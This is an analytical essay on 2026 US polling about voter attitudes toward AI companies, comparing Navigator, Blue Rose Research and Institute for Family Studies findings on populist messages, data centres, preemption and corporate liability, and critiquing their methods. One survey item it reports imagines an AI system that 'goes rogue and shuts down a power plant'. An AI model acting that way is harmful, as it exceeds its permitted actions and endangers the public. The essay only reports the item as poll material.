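| Most concerned about too much influence by | All | Democrats | Independents | Other Republicans | MAGA Republicans |
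|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire CEOs | 52% | 65% | 50% | 39% | 36% |
| Oil and gas companies | 40% | 47% | 42% | 37% | 26% |
| Drug and health insurance companies | 35% | 33% | 37% | 35% | 38% |
| Technology and AI companies | 34% | 36% | 32% | 28% | 34% |

Democrats were 29 points more likely than MAGA Republicans to pick billionaire CEOs, but only two points more likely to pick technology and AI companies. This suggests that a campaigner who wants Republican support should criticise the industry rather than its executives' wealth. The evidence is indirect, though. A Republican who doesn't mind oil companies has a pick left for another industry, which narrows the gap on technology, and each Republican subgroup probably contains only about 200 people.

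Voters from different parties agreed more on what to do. In the battleground survey, 86% said it was important for the next Congress to strengthen safety standards for Big Tech, social media and AI companies, including more than three-quarters of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The question included no opposing argument, so the result overstates how firm that support is. Still, the 21-point gap between the two results suggests that many voters want safety standards without thinking executives are corrupt.

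### Children and costs first, jobs last

Navigator also asked people how concerning they found a series of messages about technology companies. At least 60% found each one "very concerning". Boudreau reports that messages about harm to children and rising costs ranked highest, while a message about AI causing job losses ranked lowest.

"Rising costs" seems to be a loose summary. In the chart of these results, the biggest concerns are AI chatbots, scams on social media and the use of AI to deny patients' claims, so the category apparently includes losing money to fraud. Different parties are also to blame in each case: the firm that built a harmful chatbot, the fraudster and perhaps the platform in a scam, and the insurer that denies a patient's claim. A campaigner seeking support for rules on AI developers could therefore use the chatbot message more easily than the other two.

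Other polling also finds that immediate threats worry voters most. *Proceed with Caution*, by Third Way, a centrist think tank close to the Democrats, found that voters worried more about scams, data misuse and online predators than about data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI. Only 7% trusted technology companies to set their own child safety policies.

The importance voters place on the underlying issues explains only part of Navigator's ranking. In a national survey in September, Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found that 60% named the cost of living as a priority for the president and Congress, 38% named health care and 16% named AI. Those priorities would favour messages about prices and insurance claims. But 44% named jobs and the economy, and the message about jobs still came last. Perhaps voters see job losses as a prediction, whereas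 they have already heard of children and patients being harmed. Even so, at least 60% found the jobs message very concerning, and Blue Rose's poll also found widespread worry about losing jobs to AI.

The ranking can help a campaigner choose which harm to talk about. It can't show whether calling executives corrupt works better than naming a harm, because the 65% and the 60% come from different types of question. Respondents saw the corrupt-elite statement in a forced-choice question, but rated how concerned they were by the harm messages.

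Another forced-choice question in the survey offered a statement that data centres promise jobs to get into communities but are really warehouses of servers that mostly run themselves. The statement cited an analysis that found one permanent job in Virginia for every $54 million invested. Voters preferred it to a more favourable statement by 62% to 22%, almost the same result as for the "corrupt elite" statement. So a specific charge of broken promises, backed by a figure, did about as well as a sweeping attack on character. But the topics differ, and 69% of these voters already disliked data centres.

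An earlier Navigator survey suggests that a message attacking the rich may not do well if it also makes an unpopular demand. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to create jobs and compete with China. One reply accepted more building but called for protecting consumers and the environment and making technology companies "pay their fair share", and it beat the argument for building by 44 points. The other called for slowing or stopping construction because data centres drain energy, raise costs and "make tech billionaires even richer", and it led by only four points.

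Most of that 40-point difference may come from the policy rather than the line about billionaires, since halting construction is a much bigger demand than making companies pay. The result may also be out of date, because opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% in that survey to 58% in September 2026, when most people wanted construction to slow or stop. Still, the reply that did better also criticised the companies for passing their costs on to consumers, but it proposed a remedy and didn't attack anyone's character.

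### Money from the industry to politicians

Navigator tested one message about political donations that named a party. It accused Trump and congressional Republicans of accepting millions from the technology industry, including AI companies, and later backing attempts to scrap laws on AI and online safety. This raised concerns for 54% of respondents, including 43% who had very serious concerns.

That is a modest result in a survey where 65% called the executives part of a corrupt elite and 67% thought the companies had a lot of influence in Washington. The most likely reason is that the message targets Republicans. In the same survey, 57% disapproved of Trump's handling of the economy, so the message may have concerned few people beyond those who already disapproved of him. It also mainly blames politicians and presents the companies as their funders. Showing a random half of the sample a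 version about "politicians in both parties" would measure how much naming Republicans weakens the message.

Damage to Republicans does not necessarily help Democrats either. Nearly a third of battleground voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of technology companies and AI. In the October national poll, 32% trusted Democrats on AI and 23% trusted Trump and Republicans, while 44% trusted neither or were unsure.

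Democratic candidates used this kind of attack widely anyway. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. The most common themes were the cost of living and a corrupt "pay-to-play Washington". Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have spent money on the message unless their own tests showed it worked. But campaigns copy one another and share consultants, and an advertisement can be popular with strategists without winning votes. Tech Oversight doesn't publish the campaigns' tests, so its count is evidence only that Democrats believed the message worked.

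### People who dislike the companies but use AI

The August report also says that people use AI despite their concerns. It combines the 65% unfavourable rating for AI companies with a national survey from December 2025, in which 77% said they used AI and 49% said they used it at least once a week. The two surveys had different respondents and were about seven months apart. If both sets of figures held for the same population, at least 42% of people would both use AI and view the companies unfavourably, because 65% and 77% add up to 42 points more than 100%. At least 14% would be weekly users with an unfavourable view.

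The October poll directly measured a similar overlap, though for opinions of AI rather than of the companies. 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI reported using it.

The overlap means that ChatGPT users can still be receptive to campaigners' criticism of the company behind it. Only 22% chose the entrepreneur statement, which should have appealed to users because it praised products that people want. Users may find it harder to accept a claim that the products themselves are harmful, because they can compare it with their own experience. In focus groups, several participants described using AI for medical advice or to save on health care, and one woman said she talked to ChatGPT "about anything".

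## Blue Rose Research: populist videos about AI and the Democratic vote

Most voters in Navigator's battleground survey called technology executives part of a corrupt elite, but the survey couldn't show whether hearing that accusation changes anyone's vote. Blue Rose Research, David Shor's firm, does message research for Democrats and has tried to measure effects on votes directly. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, from March 2026, reports on the last slide that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The earlier slides use polling to explain why voters might respond to such videos.

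### AI and the "rigged" economy

Blue Rose argues that voters see high prices and AI as a single threat. In December 2025, 61% of Americans said life had become less affordable over the past year, and most thought the economy favoured the rich. According to the firm, people expect AI to benefit the same elite, so they judge any AI policy by asking who is looking out for them. They also want more than ordinary regulation. In March, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Only 26% trusted leaders in government and industry who say AI will not cause widespread job losses.

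The table shows the main forced-choice questions. In each pair, the first figure is the share who chose the first option. The first two questions come from a December survey of 6,265 people and the other three from a survey of 6,594 people on 11 March.

| Options | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite, or mostly fair to people who work hard | 64% – 26% | 88% – 6% | 67% – 23% | 41% – 47% |
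| Stronger price controls, or corporations set their own prices | 56% – 22% | 68% – 13% | 52% – 23% | 44% – 31% |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, or help companies compete | 58% – 20% | 67% – 15% | 56% – 23% | 50% – 24% |
| Limit AI profits and make companies pay for lost jobs, or let the market decide profits | 55% – 24% | 64% – 18% | 55% – 24% | 46% – 30% |
| Fund worker protection by taxing the companies that profit most from AI, or by taxing fortunes above $50 million | 49% – 27% | 47% – 33% | 48% – 26% | 50% – 20% |

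The question about helping workers combines several claims in each option. The first option offers new jobs and benefits such as health care, "even if that means limiting" what technology companies can earn. The second offers incentives that would let America outcompete the rest of the world, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Neither option fits someone who wants to retrain workers without limiting profits, or someone who wants to help both workers and companies. About a fifth of respondents said they were not sure.

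The liability question combines a limit on profits with a duty to pay for lost jobs, though a voter could want one without the other. The proposal would also make "tech companies" pay, but the employer that replaces its staff with AI may be a bank or a supermarket.

Voters' answers on AI don't closely match their answers on whether the economy is rigged. Harris voters were 47 points more likely than Trump voters to call the economy rigged, but only 17 points more likely to choose help for workers and 18 points more likely to choose company liability. If views about AI came mainly from a belief that the system is rigged, the AI questions should divide the parties about as much as the economy question does. Half of Trump voters wanted to help workers even at the companies' expense, although more of them considered the economy fair than rigged. Blue Rose could test its theory better by comparing,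 within each party, the AI views of voters who call the economy rigged with those of voters who call it fair.

Some journalists nevertheless reported the theory as a finding, as in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. The closest question in the slides was whether people trust leaders who say AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, and 56% did not.

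The tax question is the most useful for a campaigner who needs Republican support. Trump voters were slightly more likely than Harris voters to choose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and much less likely to choose a tax on large fortunes. Navigator found a similar pattern, with a wide party gap over billionaires and almost none over technology companies. Respondents had to assume that the government would fund the programme and choose who should pay, so their answers don't show that half of Trump voters support a new tax.

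Agreement between the parties may also shrink once they are debating a specific bill. The political scientist Andy Hall points out in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that both parties support regulating AI when the questions are broad, but a clear party gap appears when they are more specific. AI was also a low priority for most voters, ranking 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose polling, though it had risen faster than any other.

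### The video experiments

Blue Rose Research used survey experiments to measure how much each video changed support for Democrats. It pooled the results for more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them by topic. Videos in the "AI-specific populism" category increased support the most.

An experiment suits the question much better than a poll that records agreement. But Blue Rose doesn't publish the average effect or its margin of error, so the lead it describes could be a tenth of a point or three points. The firm also doesn't explain how it selected the videos, how it decided which ones were populist, or how many people watched each one.

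Even with those details, the comparison between topics would be weaker than the test of any one video. Randomly assigning viewers to videos doesn't prevent some topics from getting better scripts and presenters. If the AI videos were also newer than the rest, they reached voters when AI mattered more to them.

Blue Rose prints one sample script, in which the narrator begins by saying that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The narrator warns that "mega-corporations" could then fire everyone and keep the profits unless voters choose an "American Stability Plan". Under the plan, anyone who loses a job to AI would get a new one, with their income protected up to $250,000. Their family would get health care without premiums, and they would keep their home as long as they are willing to work. The corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan.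 The narrator says opponents of the plan "work for the bots" and are lying when they claim the country can't afford it.

Like the British Workers message, the script is only partly an argument against AI companies, because it mostly blames employers. The narrator accuses corporations of putting profit first, and the lie in the script is about the cost of helping workers. The narrator doesn't accuse AI developers of hiding risks or racing recklessly.

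The promises alone could win votes, since a guaranteed job, income, home and health care would appeal to many people who have no opinion about AI companies. To find out how much the attack on the mega-corporations adds, Blue Rose would need to test the plan and the attack separately.

The experiments also measured support for Democrats, which is the wrong measure for a group that wants safety rules. Blue Rose doesn't report whether viewers became more worried about dangerous AI or more willing to support independent testing. A voter might move towards the Democrats because of the health care promise without changing their views on AI. If the videos make AI regulation look like a Democratic cause, they could make it harder to pass a law that needs Republican votes.

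### Results for individual messages

Blue Rose did publish effect sizes for some other AI messages in the same month. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), its slides for the climate coalition America Is All In, includes messages for candidates for governor. Each message's percentile shows how it ranks among others.

| Message | Gain in support | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | 1.9 points | 95th |
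| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 points | 92nd |
| Stop AI from copying artists' work without consent or pay | 1.3 points | 69th |
| Put children's safety first | 1.3 points | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" over data centres | 0.6 points | 30th |
| Stand up to Big Tech over data centres that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 points | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 points | 20th |

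The two messages that most directly attack the technology industry did worse than four that offer protection from a particular harm. Blue Rose concludes that "abstract concepts like fairness and corruption" are less effective. This is hard to reconcile with its advice to campaign on a rigged economy, although the two sets of slides don't strictly contradict each other. Both weak messages were about data centres, while the sample video was about jobs and promised viewers far more.

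The best message also criticizes companies. It says that machines should not make decisions about people's health care and legal rights, then promises to "stop corporations from hiding behind algorithms". Because the two arguments appear together, the result can't show which of them helped. It does show that a message can do well when criticism of corporations is secondary.

Percentiles make these differences look larger than they are. Moving from the 28th percentile to the 95th adds only 1.3 points of support. A point can decide a close election, but reliably measuring a difference that small takes a very large sample or a good statistical model. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) tested 21 messages on 5,474 people. If each person saw one message, about 260 people saw each message, enough to measure a share near 50% only to within six points. But the firm may show each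 person several messages, and it uses modelling at least in its work for Inclusive Abundance, a group that wants government to build more and cut red tape. Small differences between messages depend on these choices, so the missing details of the method matter for the video results too.

Blue Rose's clients also draw different lessons about whom to blame. Inclusive Abundance's *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* (2026) reports a test with 3,007 people in 50 competitive congressional districts. When the firm asked who was responsible for rising costs, respondents selected "wealthy elites and billionaires" 59% of the time and "big corporations" 58% of the time. They selected "politicians who'd rather fight than fix problems" about ten points more often. The result suits Inclusive Abundance, which wants politicians to get things built, and the question wasn't about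 AI. But it is a reason to doubt that blaming corporations is always what voters most want to hear.

The choice of company probably also matters. In a December 2025 survey in the slides for America Is All In, 78% of respondents had a favourable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon. For OpenAI, 29% had a favourable opinion and 36% an unfavourable one, and 79% didn't know enough about Anthropic to rate it. Blaming "mega-corporations" is safer than blaming Google, because listeners can think of a company they already dislike.

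### The objection from ITIF

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is a detailed attack on the March report. It calls the report "a Democratic Party messaging document" and accuses Blue Rose of asking leading questions. ITIF has its own interest in the subject, because some of its donors would presumably have to pay the taxes and compensation that Blue Rose asked about. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year.

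ITIF is right that the report serves a party. Blue Rose openly judges the videos by how much they help Democrats, and the party's House and Senate campaign committees cite the firm in *Republicans’ Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (DCCC and DSCC, 2025). But the partisan purpose is not a reason to assume that the experiments are wrong, since a party that spends money on advertising needs to know what works. Selective publication is a bigger worry, because a firm with more than 1,000 video tests can choose which patterns to show the public.

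ITIF's complaint about false choices is also largely right, but ITIF exaggerates the problem by shortening the question about workers. It quotes the pro-company option without the words about America outcompeting the rest of the world, which are the main reason to choose that option. The full question is still lopsided, since it asks people to accept job losses in return for that benefit, but it is less so than the version ITIF criticises.

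ITIF also claims that Blue Rose primed respondents by describing the economy as "already rigged for the elite" before measuring their views. The report uses that phrase in its introduction for readers. The 64% who called the economy rigged were answering a forced-choice question in December, three months before the report. The main AI questions went to a different sample. Earlier questions in either survey could have influenced the answers, but ITIF gives no evidence that they did.

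In the same critique, ITIF says that Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, and emphasized the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures are on the same slide, along with a question ITIF doesn't mention, in which 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF would have had a better case against the slides for America Is All In. Their list of key takeaways gives 69% as the share who think that "AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society", without mentioning that the question was about AI more intelligent than humans.

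That 69% also complicates using the report to argue against messages about the technology, because more people expected harm from superhuman AI than called the economy rigged. Without a published comparison between populist videos and videos about losing control of AI, the report can't show which belief is more useful in a campaign.

ITIF has a stronger case when it says that Blue Rose confuses anger about prices with fear of AI. The two sets of questions came from different surveys, and the party gaps suggest that the attitudes are at least partly separate.

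ITIF's best point concerns the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, for which Blue Rose gives no source. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is known for gloomy predictions about work, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%, according to Free Systems' summary. Economists in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. If the sample video moved votes, the invented-sounding statistic may have contributed, and an honest campaign could not count on the same effect. However, ITIF goes too far in describing the experiments as a measurement of this one false claim, because the script is a single example from more than 1,000 videos.

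### AI in fundraising emails

Campaigns keep most of their message tests private, but their fundraising emails are easier to study. In Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain*, Hall analysed about 280,000 emails that candidates had sent since 2017. Attacks on billionaires became much more common after Trump's second inauguration, where technology executives sat in the front row. During Joe Biden's presidency, roughly 4–5% of Democratic emails mentioned billionaires. The share rose above 20% in early 2025 before settling at around 15%.

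Only about 0.7% of Democratic emails in 2026 were substantively about AI, triple the share a year earlier. Nearly 40% of the Democratic members of Congress who send emails had mentioned AI in at least one that year. The most left-wing members mentioned it more than ten times as often as centrists, and Elizabeth Warren brought it up in more than 7% of her emails.

Hall read all 73 of the 2026 emails about AI, then had an AI model, Claude Fable, sort them by topic. In 63 of them, the candidate presented AI as a threat. The largest category, at 26%, was AI as an instrument of money, oligarchy and corruption. Data centres and energy costs came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs fourth, at 12%.

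Those percentages amount to about 19 emails on oligarchy and nine on jobs. A few emails from one sender could change the order, and so could sorting them differently, since an email about billionaires replacing workers fits both categories. The figures still support Hall's broader observation that Democrats were adding AI to an existing attack on the rich. The Blue Rose sample video instead starts with jobs and spends most of its time on what the government would do for people who lose them.

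Republicans have also cast technology companies as villains. Their anti-technology emails peaked around 2021, at almost the level that Democratic attacks on Musk later reached. The emails mainly complained that social media companies were censoring people. That complaint faded over the following years without producing a clear policy agenda. Hall suggests that parties may attack the technology industry more when they are out of power. Both peaks fit this explanation, but two cases are very little evidence. The history shows that Republican politicians will blame these companies when the charge suits their supporters, but it doesn't show how Republican voters respond to anti-elite arguments about AI. The Institute for Family Studies has tested that directly.

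Hall argues that emails are evidence of what works because campaigns constantly test them against open rates and donations. But a donation shows that an email persuaded a supporter to give, which is different from winning over an undecided voter. The donors are also unusual. In *Hook and Squeeze*, the political scientist Adam Bonica (2026) matched more than 300 million donations to age data from voter registration lists. He found that the people who respond to the party's high-pressure fundraising messages are overwhelmingly elderly, and that a small number of them provide most of the money. One 85-year-old in Ohio had made more than 7,800 donations. Language that appeals to these donors may do little to persuade swing voters.

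Television and online advertisements are a better guide to what campaigns think will persuade voters, and their emphasis was different. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that advertisements mentioning data centres cost more than $45 million from January to August, split almost evenly between supporters of Republican and Democratic candidates. Both sides mostly made the same complaints about tax breaks and electricity bills. By the end of October the total had reached $173 million, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Democrats had rarely targeted the industry before. Tech Oversight counted only two advertisements by them and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024.

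The Democrats' success in the November midterms also cannot show that attacks on technology companies won votes. Abbott and DeVeaux (2026) found in *Democrats Finally Ran as Economic Populists* that the year's surge in attacks on billionaires and corruption came from new candidates rather than party leaders. They have long urged Democrats to adopt economic populism and cite their own survey experiments in its favour. But they also note that even the *New York Times* editorial board, which praised the populist message, called Trump's unpopularity "the main engine" of the victories.

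## Institute for Family Studies: anti-elite arguments and Republican voters

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank in Virginia, has studied how Republican voters respond to attacks on the AI industry. In December 2025 it surveyed almost 6,200 American voters, and 44% agreed with a Republican senator that AI is operating to install "a rich and powerful elite". In an experiment on candidates in the same survey, Trump voters in strongly Republican states said they would turn against Republicans who wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

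### The institute's position and its sample

The institute campaigns against federal preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own rules on AI. It announced in the press release *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) that 57% of voters opposed adding preemption to a military spending bill and 19% supported it. This was the institute's third poll on the subject in six months.

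Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge this history but say they worded every question as neutrally as they could. (Lyman Stone is not the Stone who ran the British study.) As evidence, they point out that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because three of the five quotations in the survey praise AI or the companies, and two of the three candidate positions would help the industry. Someone who hates AI could have objected to these even if other questions leaned against AI.

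The sample combined a national survey with extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, which the institute calls red (Republican) states, and in Michigan, which it calls purple (closely divided). Nationally, 36% called AI "a big threat", 35% called it "concerning" and 8% called it "exciting".

### Five quotations without their authors

Toscano and Stone took statements about AI from five public figures, removed the names and showed them in random order.

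| Author | Main claim | Type of argument | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI should "cultivate moral discernment" and make systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | Asks builders to act morally, accuses nobody | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | The AI revolution works against "the working man" and is installing a rich and powerful elite | Mixes an attack on an elite with an attack on the technology | 44% |
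| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will make life much better | Praises the technology | 38% |
| David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | America must help its companies win by clearing away red tape | Supports the companies | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | Praises the technology | 32% |

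Disagreement was 18% for Altman, 21% for Sacks and 31% for Andreessen. Agreement exceeded disagreement by more for Hawley's statement than for any of those three, including Altman, whose lead was 20 points. Fewer than 24% must therefore have disagreed with Hawley, and about a third or more must have taken neither side, compared with 44% each for Altman and Sacks. Many voters evidently had no firm reaction to these arguments.

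Of the five statements, Hawley's comes closest to blaming AI companies, but it doesn't name a company or accuse anyone of lying about risks or racing recklessly. Its complaint about working people would apply no matter who built the systems. It also claims that AI undermines "our most cherished ideals" and America itself. Voters could agree with the statement because they fear for their jobs, resent tycoons, or think chatbots corrupt the young.

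Like arguments that blame AI companies, the Pope's statement assumes that the conduct of AI builders matters. But the Pope is making a request, not an accusation like Hawley's, and an AI executive could endorse it without changing anything. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans strongly agree with statements calling for "robust protections against AI", although the Pope's statement calls for conscience rather than protections and Hawley's proposes no remedy.

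The 16-point gap between the two statements can't be attributed to any one difference, because they differ in topic, tone and length. The Pope's religious language ("a genuine reverence for life") may also appeal to voters who care little about AI. The test also can't show whether Hawley's attack on an elite does better than a warning about the technology, because none of the five statements describes AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

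Hawley's 44% also doesn't show that the right-wing version is weaker than Navigator's "corrupt elite" statement, which 65% chose. Navigator made people choose between two statements, while Hawley's statement was presented alone and respondents could easily decline to take a side.

Toscano and Stone don't break the quotation results down by party, so it isn't clear how many Republicans agreed with Hawley. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from the roughly 500 respondents in that heavily Republican state. Only 23% agreed with Andreessen, while 40% disagreed. They split almost evenly, 30% to 29%, on Sacks's case for deregulation, which came from a Republican White House, although voters nationally agreed with it by a margin of 14 points. However, Utah is unusually religious, and the figures include its Democrats.

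Removing the speakers' names helped isolate the effect of the words, but voters normally know who is speaking. Republicans might like Hawley's attack better if they knew a Republican had made it, and Democrats might like it less.

### The candidate experiment

The second test was a randomised experiment. Respondents considered a candidate for Congress in their own district in 2026. Chance decided whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican and which of three positions the candidate supported:

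- making AI companies legally liable for harm to children;
- limiting states' power to regulate AI;
- granting faster permits for power plants that supply AI data centres.

Each person saw one of the six combinations and said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely". In the table, "positive" means more people said "more likely" than "less likely".

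| Candidate's position | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Company liability for harm to children | Positive nationally and in the six states | Positive nationally and in the six states |
| Limits on state AI laws | About neutral nationally, more negative in the six states | Strongly negative |
| Faster permits for power plants | About neutral nationally, more negative in the six states | Strongly negative |

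"Trump voters" here includes conservatives who didn't vote in 2024, and "Harris voters" includes liberals who didn't vote.

Toscano and Stone also divided the country into the 17 states where Trump did best (red), the 17 in the middle (purple), and the remaining 16 plus Washington, DC (blue). Harris voters' views of preemption varied little between the three groups, but Trump voters' views varied a great deal. Trump voters in red states were strongly negative about Republican candidates who supported preemption. In purple states, supporting it did not hurt these candidates among Trump voters, and in blue states Trump voters favoured them.

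The blue-state result contradicts the institute's conclusion that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials". It may also be the least reliable result, because none of the six states with extra respondents is blue. If the 6,200 people were spread evenly across the six combinations of three state groups and two political camps, each score would come from about 170 people and have a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

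The institute's summary page, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, also goes further than the data when it says that these voters will oppose Republican candidates who push policies to accelerate AI. In the experiment, these voters penalized candidates for supporting preemption. But for building power plants faster, the most literal way to accelerate AI among the policies tested, Toscano and Stone report at most "some extremely modest negative effects" in red states.

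Support for preemption is a poor measure of how people feel about AI companies. A conservative in Tennessee may oppose preemption because it would restrict a Republican legislature, while a conservative in California may welcome it because it would restrict a Democratic one. This difference would produce the pattern in the experiment even if both had the same opinion of OpenAI. Sacks has made the same distinction, arguing that Trump's executive order against state AI laws was needed to block "woke" rules in Democratic states.

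The liability result is better evidence about blaming companies, because the candidate would hold them liable for harm they cause, and the result was positive among both parties' voters. But it concerns harm to children, who are especially sympathetic victims. The experiment didn't include a candidate who would hold companies liable for harm to adults, or one who promised to stand up to a rich elite. It tested policies that might follow from an anti-elite argument, but didn't test the argument itself.

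### Why reported vote shifts exaggerate

Toscano and Stone advise readers to take the reported vote shifts "with a grain of salt", but they also call the results "genuine causal estimates". Both descriptions are partly right, because random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but the experiment measured people's own guesses about whether their vote would change.

People are bad at this kind of guess. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock 2021) shows that people asked how their attitude changed often report their current attitude instead. A loyal Republican may say "more likely" about almost any Republican candidate, and someone who dislikes preemption may say "less likely" without intending to vote differently.

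Suppose 100 Trump voters hear that the local Republican candidate supports preemption. Forty dislike the idea and say it makes them less likely to vote for the candidate, ten say more likely, and the rest say it makes no difference. The net score is minus 30, but the candidate loses no votes if all 100 would still choose the Republican over a Democrat.

Graham and Coppock's alternative is to ask people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the two methods after a new variant of COVID appeared. When asked directly, 39% of people said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% under the alternative. Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2023) used both methods to study the effects of Trump's indictment over classified documents, including on voting. SurveyMonkey, which took part,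 describes a similar reduction. Direct questions about change also give the wrong direction for an effect far more often than the alternative does. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to Graham and Coppock's paper, does not change that conclusion.

The comparison between positions is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any score. Party loyalty should affect a Trump voter's answer about a Republican candidate similarly whichever position the candidate takes, so it probably doesn't explain why liability did better than preemption. Loyalty should also have raised the red-state scores, which makes the red-state penalty more striking. Red-state Republicans very likely do dislike preemption, but it is less clear how many would vote on that basis.

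*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) found that voters opposed a moratorium on state AI laws by three to one, and the Institute for Family Studies describes the opposition in its 2025 polls as bipartisan. Six months later, Trump voters nationally were about neutral towards candidates who wanted to limit those laws, even on a type of question that tends to produce exaggerated answers. Other issues or party loyalty may have mattered more to many of them.

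Trump's ratings show something similar. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans said their priority in AI was safety and 18% said innovation. Only 28% thought Trump put safety first, yet 40% approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure.

Toscano and Stone also claim that Trump voters in red states would switch if they had to choose between a "pro-AI" and an "anti-AI" candidate, but each respondent saw only one candidate. Voters may be more likely to switch in a primary, where they can choose another Republican, and Toscano and Stone write that primary threats from the right may be strongest in red states. But the question was about the candidate in the 2026 election and didn't mention a primary.

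### Penalties for five kinds of harm

Toscano and Stone's most useful result for campaigners worried about frontier AI comes from a simpler survey question, which asked whether companies should face "major financial fines or penalties" if their systems caused various harms.

| What the AI system does | Support penalties |
|---|---|
| Persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
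| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

The power plant scenario combines an argument about the technology, the danger of a machine acting on its own, with the question of whether the company should pay. Support was almost the same as when a chatbot encouraged a suicide, a kind of harm that has already led to lawsuits. Voters did not seem to think that an AI system "going rogue" excuses its maker.

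The question may work well because respondents don't have to believe that a disaster is likely. Doubt about that may have held back the British message about runaway AI. Someone who thinks rogue AI is science fiction can still say that the company should be penalized if it happens, so 69% support for penalties doesn't mean that 69% are worried about rogue AI.

Support rose with the seriousness of the harm, from bad study help to loss of life, which may explain most of the ranking. The scenarios leave out whether the company had been careless, ignored warnings or tested the system properly. Support for a fine after a blackout is also not the same as support for safety tests beforehand. The results show that a message can combine accountability and catastrophe and keep most voters' support, but they don't show that the combination persuades more people than either would alone.

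In the red states, support for penalties tended to be a few points above the national average, especially in the suicide, power plant and terrorist cases. The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news site, presented the state results as the views of "Republican voters", but they include all voters in those states, Democrats among them. The evidence about Republicans comes from other parts of the survey, such as the candidate experiment and policy questions. About 80% of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Toscano and Stone report strong support for regulating AI in both parties.

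### The conservative argument for liability

Republican fundraising emails around 2021 attacked technology companies mainly for censorship, while the Institute for Family Studies focuses on the family. Toscano and Stone point to "companion" apps that app stores rate as suitable for children aged four, and conclude that many companies' commercial interests are directly at odds with how most Americans think AI should be used. They apply an old principle of liability to the new product, arguing that a company that sells "intelligence" takes on the moral and legal duties that go with intelligence in a human being. In the institute's release, Toscano says that Americans support innovation but won't sacrifice the wellbeing of families and communities for it.

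Conservatives also make a version of the charge that the companies have bought influence, aimed at a Republican White House. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Toscano blames the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on the adviser Sacks, whom he calls "a representative of Big Tech" with interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base". This argument is populist in the strict sense, since it sets ordinary Republicans against a technology elite. It also lets Trump's supporters oppose the policy while blaming someone other than Trump.

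Appeals to self-government serve the same purpose. In early 2026 the White House told Republican lawmakers in Utah that it opposed HB 286, a bill that would have made frontier AI companies publish plans for preventing harm to children and the public. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained in Politico's *Poll* (2026) about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems. Fiefia was applying conservatives' distrust of bureaucracy, which is usually aimed at regulators, to an official who was trying to prevent regulation.

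### The conservative argument against it

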